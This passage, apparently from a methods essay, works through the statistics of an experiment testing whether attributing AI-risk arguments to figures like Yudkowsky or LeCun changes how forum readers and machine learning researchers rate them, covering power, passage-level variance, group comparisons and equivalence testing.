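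The example design is less precise at measuring whether it matters that a name fits the argument. That effect is a difference between two differences, each based on six passages, so its standard error is about twice as large. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 11 points or more. It would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the 9-point effect in the chimpanzee example, so the plan makes this a secondary question.

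### Is it right to generalize to other passages?

Simonsohn disagrees with part of this approach. He cares more about ruling out other explanations than about generalizing to other materials, and he thinks a more sophisticated average can distract experimenters from looking at each item. Random-effects models usually assume that the effects of passages fall symmetrically around the average, but he sees no reason why they should.

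His objection has some force here, because nobody can draw passages at random from all possible arguments about AI risk. The 12 passages would represent, at best, arguments the same writers might have produced by the same procedure. A researcher could instead ask only whether names change ratings of these 12 passages. The middle term of the formula would then disappear, and the study could detect an effect of about 0.13, or a little over 3 points.

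That would be a legitimate question, but people would take the answer to apply to forum readers and AI arguments in general. If the average effect across all such arguments were zero and b were 0.2, an analysis that ignored the differences between passages would report a significant effect about 21% of the time. The main analysis should therefore account for those differences. The researcher can report the narrower result next to it, clearly labeled, along with Simonsohn's chart of each passage.

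### Comparing the two groups

A significant effect among forum readers and a nonsignificant one among machine learning researchers would not show that the groups differ. The effects could be 5.5 and 4 points. The researcher has to test the difference directly, and it has its own standard error. With N readers in each group,

SE² = 2 × [a²/N + 2s²/(N × m)] + d²/K

The terms for readers double because there are two groups of readers. Both groups rate the same 12 passages, so the term for passages changes too. If a passage makes LeCun's name look odd to everyone, it shifts the source effect equally in both groups, and the shift cancels out when the researcher subtracts one effect from the other. This leaves d, the spread across passages in the difference between the groups' source effects.

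If passages affected both groups in exactly the same way, d would be zero and the smallest difference the study could detect would be about 0.20 standard deviations, or 5 points. If the effects in the two groups were unrelated, it would rise to 0.32, or 8 points. The study could therefore detect the 5-point difference in the first invented example only if d were zero.

Real differences could easily be smaller. If the effect were 0.22 among forum readers and half that among machine learning researchers, the difference would be 0.11. Even in the best case, each group would need well over 1,000 people to detect it, about twice the number who took the 2023 LessWrong census.

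People who don't know the names also drop out of the comparison. If 95% of forum readers and 40% of machine learning researchers knew Yudkowsky, 380 readers and 160 researchers would remain, and the smallest detectable difference would rise from 0.20 to about 0.27 even if d were zero. The study is therefore much better at showing whether forum readers react to names than whether they react more than other people do.

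### How to report that names made no difference

A nonsignificant result can mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too imprecise to find it. An equivalence test can distinguish these by checking whether the data rule out effects as large as the smallest one that matters, in either direction. If that smallest effect is 5 points, the researcher tests whether the data rule out an effect of 5 or more, and then whether they rule out −5 or less. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5.

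The standard error in the example design is about 1.9 points, so a 90% interval would extend about 3.3 points on either side of the estimate. If forum readers rated passages 1 point higher under the doomer's name, the interval would run from −2.3 to 4.3, and the researcher could report that the average effect was too small to matter by the agreed standard. If the estimate were 3 points, the interval would run from −0.3 to 6.3. That result wouldn't be significant either, but the researcher couldn't conclude that names have no effect, because the true effect might be 6 points.

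The example design is a little too small for this purpose. If names made no difference, it would have only about a 60% chance of passing the equivalence test. With 24 passages the chance would be about 85%, which is another reason to write more of them. If the critic and the defender instead agreed on a wider limit of 8 points, they could dismiss an effect larger than the one among economists.

Passing the test would show only that the average effect is small. Simonsohn reanalyzed a study in which 105 students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. The paper reported that pose did not affect how often students chose Black partners, and the averages were almost equal, at 23% and 22%. But about half of the individual photographs showed significant effects, some in each direction. Students chose one man 47% of the time in a constricted pose and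 13% in an expansive one.

The same thing could happen with 12 passages, so the researcher should check whether the difference between names varies across passages more than chance would explain. With 67 forum readers per credit, the difference between two names on a single passage has a standard error of about 4.3 points. If names had no effect on any passage, the highest of the 12 differences would typically be about 7 points and the lowest about −7. A difference of 15 points on one passage would need an explanation, even if the average difference were zero.
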